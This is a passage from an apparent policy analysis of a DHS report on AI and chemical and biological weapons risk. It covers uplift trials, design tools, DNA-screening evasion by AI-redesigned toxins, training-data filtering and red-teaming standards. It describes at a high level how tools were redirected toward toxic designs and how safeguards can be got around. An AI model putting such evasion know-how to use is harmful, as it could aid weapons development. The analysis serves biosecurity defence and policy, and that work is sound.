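In the design stage, a beginner's skill may soon matter less than the software's capabilities. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can increasingly do some design work themselves, including work with the specialized biological models that DHS treated separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, reports that such agents have outperformed the median human expert on several tasks, including DNA design and laboratory automation.

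Callahan's statement has held up better for laboratory work than might have been expected. No public trial has shown that AI enables novices to finish laboratory work they could not have finished with the internet. But the largest trial used models that are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case. Nobody has published an equally large laboratory trial of the models people use today, so "not yet" is an assumption for those models.

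All of these studies were about biology, so the chemical half of Callahan's statement remains untested in public. The laboratory trials also recruited only beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot wrong answers. The worrying cases that have come to light involve trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, noted that no law had required the company to block them. None of this shows that a scientist used AI to make a weapon, but it does suggest that researchers should test people with some training next, even though they would be harder to recruit.

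### The dispute over plausibility

Some specialists think the current debate about CBRN weapons has lost touch with real threats. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, called it "so fantastical as to be unserious". They wrote that while headlines focus on hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons, Russia is using chemical weapons in Ukraine and the Chinese military is rethinking biological warfare. They argued that something similar happened after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when people from neighboring or unrelated fields promoted untested scenarios and drowned out the specialists. Policymakers then lost interest when no such weapons were found after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the government was unprepared when other states used them. The government has also closed many of the committees, reports and conferences that once brought technical knowledge into these decisions.

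Part of this criticism applies to the DHS report, which relied heavily on AI developers, who know more about models than about weapons. But CWMD was a specialist office of the kind Arnold and Mauroni want to keep, and Callahan had tried to calm the discussion, complaining to the Washington AI Network about reports with "fairly breathless language in the headings".

Others reject the view that the danger is speculative. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report published the same month, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argued that new actors are gaining abilities once limited to state weapons programs, and listed AI uplift among the causes. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) disputed the belief that inexperience will stop most amateurs. They drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory work to argue that the simplest route to misuse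 needs only basic skills. Their argument rests on expert judgment, which has the same weaknesses here as in the DHS report, but one trial result supports it. In the study by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the beginners who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a skill the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The number of successful attacks depends on how many people try and how likely each is to succeed. Uplift trials measure something about the likelihood of success, but they can't measure how many people would try, because the participants are paid volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, makes a related distinction between what these evaluations measure and an estimate of the risk.

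On the evidence so far, Arnold and Mauroni are right that a capable chatbot is not enough to make an attack plausible, and that the coverage has often ignored this. Their argument is weaker if it means that AI's help is only hypothetical, because researchers have now measured that help and found it large for work on a computer. Arnold and Mauroni want officials to use more data on how states and groups are pursuing these weapons, which would help estimate what trials can't measure. In 2024 a DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that CWMD would add AI to its regular threat and risk assessments, which would have been a natural place to combine this data with trial results.

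## What the report found about biological and chemical design tools

DHS found that specialized AI tools for biology and chemistry were useful in 2024 for designing molecules and studying toxins, but unreliable. According to Axios, DHS noted that some of these models had high failure rates, doubtful data and a tendency to confabulate, or produce plausible but false output. DHS expected further development to make the tools more accurate. It warned that easier molecular design would also help people plan and carry out attacks.

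### What the tools take in and put out

Most biological design tools work with proteins or DNA. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order determines how the chain folds and much of what it does. Some tools use that order to predict a protein's likely three-dimensional shape or estimate a property such as stability. AlphaFold, the best-known example, was trained on the measured structures of about 200,000 proteins, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

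Other tools work in the opposite direction. The scientist describes the protein they want, such as one that attaches to a particular molecule, and the tool proposes amino acid sequences that might produce it. Genome language models learn which DNA letters tend to follow which, much as a chatbot does with words, and can then write new stretches of DNA.

A chemist enters a molecule's structure into a retrosynthesis tool, which returns possible routes for making it, each a series of reactions leading back to simpler starting materials. The tool helps more with making molecules than with inventing them, although a chemist can pair it with a separate AI model that proposes new ones. A promising route may still fail in practice, for instance because one reaction yields too little product.

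Design tools can propose molecules that nobody has described before, whereas chatbots mostly recombine what people have already written. But a chatbot answers in sentences a beginner can read, while a design tool usually produces a string of letters or a set of coordinates with a score attached. The user has to set a sensible problem, judge which of many candidates are worth testing, and then make and test them. Design tools also can't refuse requests as a chatbot can. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a model that works with biological sequences cannot tell what the user intends. This is one reason DHS wanted stricter standards for access to biological design and retrosynthesis tools, which it called "high-risk specialized tools", according to MeriTalk.

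Biologists describe engineering work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results. The National Academies found that AI helped most with ideas and design, and somewhat with analyzing results. Better predictions can also replace some laboratory work. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper, describes these AI models as compressing trial and error into predictions on a computer. But someone still has to build and test the chosen design.

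In October 2024, six months after DHS submitted its report, MITRE (2024), a nonprofit research organization that works for the government, reached a similar view. It called access to models, data and computing power, and the technical knowledge to use them, "serious chokepoints". It concluded that AI made enhanced or new biological agents more conceivable, but that few organizations could create one.

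### How much protection a high failure rate gives

The DHS report found that the tools often fail and that they lower the barrier to an attack. Whether tools that often fail can still lower that barrier depends on how many failures a user can tolerate.

Suppose 1% of a tool's proposals work, and each succeeds or fails independently. A laboratory that can make and test 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. A person who can test only five has about a 5% chance. If the tool improves until 20% of its proposals work, that person's chance rises to 67%, while the laboratory's rises only from about 95% to nearly 100%.

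A high failure rate is therefore a much bigger obstacle for people with few resources than for a well-equipped group. It also means the expected gain in accuracy mattered more for security than the tools' performance in 2024. Press accounts of the report give no failure rates and do not identify the tools DHS had in mind, so it is hard to check how far the tools had to improve. Axios added that some AI experts thought certain errors might be hard to fix because they were central to how the models work.

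The situation was similar in chemistry. *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design*, a January 2025 review, found that AI already helped with tasks such as relating a molecule's structure to its activity, but that generative design did not yet seem to be of "genuine utility" for inventing new molecules in drug projects. This supports DHS's caution about reliability, but the finding does not apply directly to poisons, because a medicine has to be safe as well as effective.

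### The drug-discovery model turned toward toxicity

The best-known demonstration of harmful chemical design came two years before the DHS report, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022). A small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used a model to look for medicines and normally wanted it to avoid toxic molecules, but for the experiment the researchers made it favor them.

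The model produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review. They included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the model predicted would be even more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) described the exercise as a thought experiment that had become a "computational proof", and as a wake-up call for companies that use AI to discover drugs.

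The experiment's result was fairly narrow. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and Urbina told Chemistry World that the predictions would include false positives. The known agents on the list suggest that the search was moving toward dangerous molecules, but an attacker gains little from rediscovering known agents. The experiment did not establish whether the new structures were poisonous or stable, or whether anyone could produce them.

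But *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* is right that the main danger does not depend on those answers. The experiment showed that skilled users of a legitimate tool could redirect it in an afternoon. This is good evidence for DHS's claim that the same abilities serve good and harmful ends. It is much weaker evidence that the tools lower the barrier for outsiders, because the experimenters were professionals working with their own model.

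### The National Academies' study

Biden's order had required a study from the National Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science. It came out in March 2025, nearly a year after DHS submitted its report. The study covered only biology, but it identified which harmful tasks the tools could do, a question DHS had mostly left open.

The committee considered three tasks and came to a different conclusion about each, as Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, summarized:

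- **Designing toxins and other biological molecules.** Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local, because a toxin does not spread from person to person.
- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Tools might predict some very specific features linked to severe disease, but they lacked data and could not capture the complexity of the biology.
- **Designing a completely new virus.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do it.

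The DHS and National Academies reports both describe the tools as dual-use, and both identify poor data as a limit and physical production as a serious obstacle. They differ mainly in how they describe the danger. DHS wrote broadly of a lower barrier to designing new molecules, while the National Academies distinguished designing a single toxin from designing something that could start a pandemic, and found that AI had made far more progress on the toxin. The National Academies' description is more useful because a finding that "AI can design biological threats" could otherwise refer to either.

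DHS expected accuracy to rise, whereas the National Academies tied progress to data because AlphaFold had depended on decades of carefully measured protein structures. The National Academies therefore proposed an "if-then" strategy, in which officials watch for particular kinds of data and capability and agree in advance how to respond. For example, if researchers establish clear links between viruses' genes and the severity of disease, officials should test whether AI models can use those links for design.

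In their reports, the National Academies wanted the government to build large, public collections of biological data for training AI, while DHS wanted to keep sensitive data out of training. These aims are compatible for most of biology but conflict over data about dangerous pathogens, which could help train models for vaccine design and are also among the warning signs in the if-then strategy.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

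The committee's conclusion about new viruses soon needed qualifying. In September 2025, six months after the committee's study, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, released *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They had used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. King, Driscoll and colleagues later published the work in *Science* as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, calling it the first generative design of complete genomes of this kind.

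The researchers used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, and chose a small, well-studied phage called ΦX174 as their template. The models were trained on the genomes of more than two million other phages, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. They generated thousands of candidate genomes. The researchers built nearly 300 of these, and 16 produced working viruses.

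The success rate was a little over 5%, counting only the candidates that the team chose to build. Most attempts failed, as DHS might have expected in 2024, but the project succeeded because the researchers could test hundreds of designs. The 16 working genomes are still an impressive result, because a single mutation can disable even the simplest genome, as King and colleagues noted when quoted in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

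Some combinations of the new phages killed strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to phages like the template. Such combinations might one day help doctors treat infections that antibiotics cannot cure.

#### How far this is from a human virus

Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in an accompanying commentary that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now existed but "the governance to safely steer it does not". King and colleagues had used models whose developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data. Inglesby and Hanke praised this precaution but warned that further training could partly undo it, Scientific American reported. How easy that would be and how much ability it would restore were open questions, they said. They argued that nobody should use such data to generate genomes for viruses that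 infect humans, animals or plants.

The phages are still a long way from a new human pathogen. They are among the simplest viruses, the researchers worked from a template, and the models had millions of related examples to learn from. Researchers also disagree about how new the results are. The preprint described "substantial evolutionary novelty", but the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites later work by Black and colleagues, who found that Evo 2's viable phages stayed within a narrow range of known relatives. It also cites studies in which DNA written by Evo 2 failed to reproduce important features of natural genomes, including their long-range organization. The review found no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory had confirmed that it worked.

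The National Academies' statement that no tool could design a virus is therefore out of date for simple phages, though their narrower judgment about viruses that could cause a pandemic still holds on the published evidence. They had also advised officials to assess the risk of weapons development if a model could "predictably" generate a new virus able to copy itself. About one in 19 attempts in the phage study succeeded, which is not very predictable but seems close enough to justify the assessment, particularly since waiting for a more reliable model would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

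### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

A design on a computer can do harm only after someone makes it. To make a protein or virus, people usually order DNA from a company, and many of these companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. The National Academies warned that AI could already design simple toxins that might get past this check. Scientists at Microsoft had been testing that possibility.

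Microsoft researchers used openly available AI tools to generate thousands of versions of a toxin with altered amino acid sequences. The tools predicted that each version would keep the original's structure and perhaps its function. In a computer simulation, most of the redesigned toxins might have gone unrecognized by screening software, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. Microsoft then worked quietly with screening companies and other specialists for ten months to improve the software, and the team distributed an update to DNA suppliers around the world. *Science* published the work in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

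Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the updated tools detected an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work like the originals. The researchers estimated that likelihood by computer and did not make the proteins, so some of these designs would probably have been harmless.

A follow-up led by the standards agency NIST tested this in the laboratory, using safe proteins as stand-ins. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape and still not work. They concluded that the tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped detection. Testing the designs also took considerable time, skill and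 money. The study is some of the best public evidence that the high failure rates DHS described were a real barrier, at least in 2025.

The updated software has performed fairly well since. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reported a harder test of four updated tools. Two exceeded the federal screening framework's requirements without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had led the original project, so he was partly testing his own team's fix. The paper called for new screening methods that do not depend on sequences alone, because design tools will continue to improve.

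The episode supports both parts of the DHS assessment. Widely available tools created a weakness that the screening companies had not anticipated, and the tools' unreliability limited the risk while people fixed it. That protection will weaken as the tools become more accurate. The case is more encouraging than DHS's general warning in one respect, because specialists found the problem and greatly reduced it before anyone is known to have exploited it.

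### Which limits have eased

Accuracy has improved most in protein design, where researchers have plenty of good data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind tool, designed proteins for seven targets that attached 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods. In another project, 97% of the AI-designed antimicrobial peptides, short protein chains that can kill microbes, were active in experiments. These are published successes on tasks that suit the technology, so they probably overstate how well a typical design would work. In a summary on its website, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, described progress in the spring of 2026 as "steady, incremental." NTI's *Risky Business* noted that developers were still working on predicting reliably which proteins would function. DHS was right to expect improvement,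 but the tools still often fail on harder problems.

The need for a skilled user has also eased because language-model agents, which can carry out a series of steps on a computer, have started to operate the design tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested seven leading models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool suited a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could also run two existing tools, though most made mistakes, often in handling data.

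Lee and colleagues gave the agents increasing amounts of biological detail, to imitate users with more knowledge, and found that this did not reliably improve the work. This result should temper the worry about beginners. Even an expert might not know what an agent needs to be told. The closed models also refused many requests involving risky biology. But agents are improving quickly, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a case in which Claude designed new proteins on its own and experiments then showed that they worked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that an AI system can lower the barrier without advancing biology, by making existing tools easier to use. This makes DHS's separation of chatbots from design tools less useful.

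The tools have always been fairly easy to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and found that almost as many were released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Of the advanced tools that the survey classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

Some kinds of data are still scarce. Raw DNA sequences are abundant, and Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. Researchers have far less data on what those sequences do in a living organism, and MITRE noted that collecting it is slow, technical work. A model can learn to write DNA that looks natural without learning what makes a virus spread or cause disease. More computing power alone will probably not solve the shortage.

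Laboratory work also remains an obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, still stressed the need for physical testing, because AI-generated designs may not be viable. DHS and the National Academies both warned that automation could change this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI agents can now operate laboratory equipment as well as biological tools, but finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk.

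The chemical tools are harder to judge. ChemCrow and Coscientist, two systems that connect GPT-4 to specialist chemistry software and robots, have planned and carried out chemical reactions, but in well-equipped laboratories with experts in charge. Biden's order did not commission a chemical counterpart to the National Academies' study, and Urbina and colleagues never made their molecules. DHS's concern about retrosynthesis tools is reasonable, but there is little public evidence about how much they would help someone who is not already a capable chemist.

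## Recommendations on training data, testing and release of AI models

DHS made recommendations for every stage of an AI model's development, from gathering training data to release. The recommendations were voluntary and depended mainly on AI companies, university laboratories and the owners of scientific databases, which DHS did not control.

### Keeping sensitive data out of training

In the report, DHS called for "criteria for tactical exclusion and/or protection of sensitive chemical and biological data", as FedScoop quoted it, such as information about sequences associated with disease or toxicity. The word "tactical" suggests a narrow exclusion that would not affect most chemical and biological data.

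Press accounts differ on who would exclude the data. The passage FedScoop quoted refers to excluding it from publicly accessible databases on which AI could train, which the database owners would have to do. Nextgov described excluding it from public training materials for large language models, which suggests a job for AI developers. Restricting the databases would keep the data from every developer, but would also inconvenience scientists who have nothing to do with AI. Filtering training sets would avoid that problem, but developers who didn't filter theirs could still use the data. Callahan seems to have wanted both. She told the Washington AI Network that developers should recognize a novel threat and then "not index it in the first place" or "ingest it into the model itself".

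Neither method does much about information that is already online. Callahan admitted to FedScoop that it would be "very hard to protect that existing content right now from AI". She saw a better opportunity in the specialized databases that biologists and chemists pay to use. These are behind firewalls, and AI developers have mostly not collected them. DHS proposed extra credentials for access and a "know-your-customer procedure", a term from banking, where banks must establish who their clients are before doing business with them. A database company would check that a new subscriber was a real scientist with a plausible reason for wanting the data. This would not stop a subscriber from misusing the data or passing it on. When FedScoop asked whether academic organizations were open to the idea, Callahan declined to answer about the high-end databases, but said people generally supported controls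 on sensitive data.

Criteria for identifying the most dangerous data have to be specific enough for a developer to sort hundreds of millions of documents, but a precise list would also help an attacker. Callahan proposed that government specialists work with the AI Safety Institute on an unclassified version that was not "a specific recipe or a laundry list". That is a sensible division of labor, but it doesn't settle how specific the criteria can safely be.

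### How filtering works

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. If a developer removes the documents on a subject before training, the model has little chance to learn it. By contrast, training a finished model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the knowledge in place, and a clever user may get it out.

Identifying which documents to remove is difficult. Suppose a collection has 100 million documents, 10,000 of them dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The filter would remove 9,500 dangerous documents and about a million harmless ones, and it would miss 500 dangerous ones. A stricter filter would miss fewer but remove more ordinary science.

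O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, dealt with this by filtering in two steps. They used an AI model to draw up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set. This step cleared about 92% of the text with very little computing. A small AI classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labeled documents, then read the rest and removed those it judged too close to the forbidden subject. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In their strongest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training text.

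O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on multiple-choice questions about biology, which served as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models were small by the standards of the leading companies, and such questions are only a rough guide to what a model could tell an attacker.

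Anthropic tried something similar with text about all four CBRN classes. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported that filtering reduced a model's margin over random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful knowledge. The score was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, and guessing would score 25%. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop. The result is encouraging but small. The unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that there was little knowledge to remove, so the experiment can't show how well filtering would work on a far more capable model.

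One failure in that experiment bears on the DHS proposal. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognizing dangerous text, and the most accurate in their preliminary test was a large model given a written description of harmful content. But when they added a classifier of this kind as a second check on real training documents, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained without any filter. They suspected that the artificial documents in the preliminary test were too unlike real ones, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt. A classifier trained on labeled examples did better. If that holds generally, written criteria from the government would help developers less than a good set of examples, though the examples would be much harder to publish.

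Later work made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This worked better than removing documents at every scale they tried. The models were ten times less likely to answer open-ended medical questions correctly, but did only slightly worse in biology, the most closely related subject, and no worse in more distant ones. Filtering also became more effective as they used more computing power for training, which matters because officials are worried about the largest models.

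### Filtering biological models

The sequences linked to disease or toxicity that DHS gave as an example matter more to biological design tools than to chatbots. Some developers of these tools already exclude such data. Evo 2's developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms including animals, plants and fungi), and the developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. Both models do poorly on tasks involving the missing viruses, but comparing a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one is a better way to measure how much the filter contributed.

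Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, which included researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained pairs of protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained one model in each pair on all the proteins in a standard collection and the other on the same collection without viral proteins. They then tested how well the models filled in hidden parts of a protein, predicted the effects of mutations, and predicted which distant parts of the chain touch when it folds.

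Filtering made the models worse with viral proteins but had almost no effect on their performance with other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins widened as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of viral mutations, while the filtered models improved only about 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). For non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

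The study also gives some support to a narrow, "tactical" exclusion. In one mid-sized model, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as a filter limited to viruses that infect humans, but raised error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. When the researchers removed only some groups of viruses, the models got worse mostly on those groups. This means the models had not learned much about one viral family from data on others, so restricting a small amount of data can have a real effect.

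But the protection was very uneven. Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss, while filtering hardly affected the prediction of mutations for some other families. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the variation. They also measured ability with viral proteins in general, which nobody can reliably convert into a risk of harm.

Filtering training data is not enough by itself to protect an open model, because anyone who has the model's weights and suitable data can train the missing ability back in. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered language models could still use sensitive information when it was supplied to them, for example through a search tool. They suggested that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could use this to its advantage by giving trusted scientists a version connected to a restricted library and withholding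 the library from everyone else.

### Tiered data and the case for openness

If developers can't rely on filtering alone, it makes sense to control the data as well, as DHS also proposed. The most detailed plan for doing so came almost two years after the report, when *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 would contain the vast majority of biological data and have no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Levels 2 and 3 cover data that link a virus's genes to what it does, with Level 2 for viruses that could cause pandemics among animals and Level 3 for those likely to infect people. Level 4 is for data on altered viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural ones.

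The controls would become stricter with each level. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss hardware keys, limits on bulk downloads, records of who opened which file, and decoy entries that no legitimate project would need. For the most sensitive data, they recommend trusted research environments, in which a scientist sends a program to a secure computer that holds the data and receives only results that have been checked. If the scientist trains an AI model there on the most hazardous data, the model's weights stay inside. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records, but these systems have rarely been used for large AI training runs.

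The plan assumes that a model needs data about a particular ability in order to acquire that ability. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models predict how well a virus will thrive using sequences alone. They would have to revise the levels if models could generalize widely from such limited data. Results from Maiwald's team, which shares some members with Bloomfield's, suggest that the assumption holds for the models tested so far.

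Many scientists dislike such restrictions because open data have served biology well. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who found the plan compelling, discussed the hardest case for it. In early 2020, laboratories around the world began work on tests and vaccines using freely shared information about the new coronavirus. Because the virus infects people, this is the kind of data that the plan's higher levels are meant to protect.

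Bloomfield and colleagues propose that governments lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This would work well a month into a pandemic but is less convincing for the first few days, when nobody knows how significant the outbreak is and an official would have to decide quickly. A rule that data on a newly discovered human virus stay open until someone decides otherwise would be safer for public health, although it would leave a gap in the controls.

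More broadly, they reply that the restrictions would be small. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), their article making the same case to a wider audience in *Science*, called for open access to continue in almost all fields and for governments to review the exceptions regularly. *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with the plan's co-author Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, estimated that 1% of biological data would be restricted. The plan also deals mainly with newly created data, which avoids the problem Callahan had with material already online. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu said that legitimate researchers should have access, but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

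Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed this framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the group had endorsed only the general idea of data controls, at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. That is still substantial support from the people such controls would affect. But agreeing in principle is easier than accepting the paperwork, and scientists at small or poorly funded institutions might find it hardest to prove that they are legitimate.

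Controls may also allow some data to become more available. In a memo, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) argued that the United States should bring its scattered federal biological data together, but warned that doing so without tiers of access would create a single target. Combining records that are harmless separately might also reveal something about a pathogen. EBRC argued that agencies could safely open data to researchers if they managed access.

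The case for narrow controls is stronger than the case against them, provided that governments keep them narrow. In 2024, DHS proposed that expert-backed guidance be written on which data are dangerous. In February 2026, Pannu told Axios that developers still had no such guidance and that some were guessing.

### Standard questions and dangerous answers

DHS proposed that the government supply standard questions and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", and that developers of language models run the test themselves. According to FedScoop's quotation, the purpose was "to improve the models", which suggests that developers would fix a model that failed. The coverage does not mention any power to stop its release.

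A threshold could apply to a single answer. Experts would decide in advance what an answer must not contain, such as the solution to a step that beginners usually cannot complete, and any answer containing it would fail. A threshold could also apply to a rate, such as the share of dangerous questions that a model answers correctly. A rate is easier to compare between companies, but it can hide one very dangerous answer among many harmless ones.

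Rare failures are a problem with either kind. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A test with 200 questions has about an 82% chance of producing no dangerous answers, in which case the developer would report a clean result. Someone who tried 3,000 times would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one. A useful standard would therefore have to specify what to ask, how many times to ask it, and how hard the testers should try to get around the safeguards.

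The government would also have to decide whether to publish the test questions. If it did, they could end up in training data, and a developer could teach a model to refuse them without making it safer in general. If it kept them secret, fewer outsiders could check their quality. Standard questions also suit chatbots but not most design tools.

O'Brien and colleagues noted that by 2025 the leading companies were using their own thresholds. Google DeepMind wrote that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. But each company had defined its own threshold, which is the inconsistency DHS had wanted to fix.

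### Why DHS wanted developers to do the testing

Callahan gave the Washington AI Network several clues about why companies, not the government, should red-team their models, but she did not explain this directly.

Callahan compared her office's work with AI developers to its work with the police. CWMD provides equipment and training to state and local officers, who are already on the streets in much greater numbers, rather than searching every city for radioactive material itself. She said that it was trying to do the same for AI developers. The comparison makes sense, since a company tests a model repeatedly while building it, and a small federal office could not keep up with every version from every company. The important difference is that developers, unlike police officers, are looking for faults in a product they want to sell.

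Callahan also thought the companies were willing to test their models properly but didn't know how. She preferred using existing law to writing new rules, and told Nover that companies that broke their voluntary commitments could face civil penalties, presumably because breaking a public promise can amount to deceiving customers. That threat is weak because the 2023 commitments were so general.

Anthropic's work on nuclear questions shows how the approach can succeed. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company built a classifier to tell dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, with help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Because the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial questions,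 ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each label was right. They repeated this until the classifier was more precise.

Here the government provided knowledge that no company could legally have, and the company did the technical work, much as Callahan had proposed. The weak point is that the questions were artificial. In Anthropic's own experiment with training data, the method that did best on artificial documents failed on real ones, so agreement on artificial questions doesn't guarantee good results with real users.

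Equipping developers was the right place to start in 2024, when the government had few testers and no agreed tests, but that didn't justify ruling out government testing later. A company can use government benchmarks badly or stop using them under commercial pressure, and only someone outside the company is likely to notice. Common benchmarks make it easier to detect the race to the bottom that Callahan feared, but they don't prevent it.

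### Outside testers and reports after release

According to MeriTalk, DHS proposed a standard framework for releasing AI models that would include third-party evaluations and red teaming before release and reports of potential hazards afterward. The companies had already promised in 2023 to use outside experts, but the framework would give them a common way to do so.

Outside testers, such as academic groups, nonprofits or specialist firms, have less reason than the developer to overlook a problem, but they depend on the developer for access. A company may give testers only a few days, a version of the model with the safeguards switched on, or no information about how it trained the model. Testers may also hesitate to upset a company that pays them. A framework could address much of this by setting a minimum period and level of access and requiring the company to publish the main results.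 The press accounts do not say whether DHS went into such detail, or what it thought should happen if a test went badly.

Hazard reports after release are necessary because testers can't anticipate everything that millions of users will try. An unchanged model may also become more dangerous when someone connects it to a new search tool or piece of laboratory software. DHS wanted these reports "to accrue information", so that developers could learn about problems found in other models. The reporting proposal, as quoted, covered foundation models, and it is unclear whether it would have included small design tools.

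A developer's options for responding to a hazard report depend on how it released the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a safeguard the same day. A company cannot recall weights it has published, so the most important decision about an open model is whether to release it. A hazard report about an open model can still help suppliers, health officials and the developers of later models.

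### Releasing models in parts

DHS proposed "granular release practices" for source code and model weights. Nextgov linked these practices to guidance for biological design tools and for foundation models built specifically for biology or chemistry. The coverage doesn't define the phrase, but it most naturally means that developers should make separate choices about what to release to whom.

A university team with a new protein design tool might publish a paper describing it and let anyone use it through a website that limits and records requests. It might share the code with other scientists but keep the weights, or give the weights only to laboratories it has checked. The team has less control with each step. It can spot and block suspicious requests made through the website. Users who have the weights can study the tool, adapt it to their own work and confirm that it works as described,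 but the team can no longer see how they use it.

Cost is likely to be the main obstacle to restricted release. Running a website for thousands of users takes money and staff that a research group may not have, whereas uploading a file is nearly free. Academic developers are also under pressure to share enough for others to reproduce their results. DHS would have needed to offer funding or shared computing along with its guidance to make restricted release realistic for many of them.

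NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) later developed the idea. It proposes levels of access based on the risk a tool poses, criteria for deciding which users are legitimate, and practices for verifying them. It also notes that managed access, besides keeping the wrong people out, gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use the tool.

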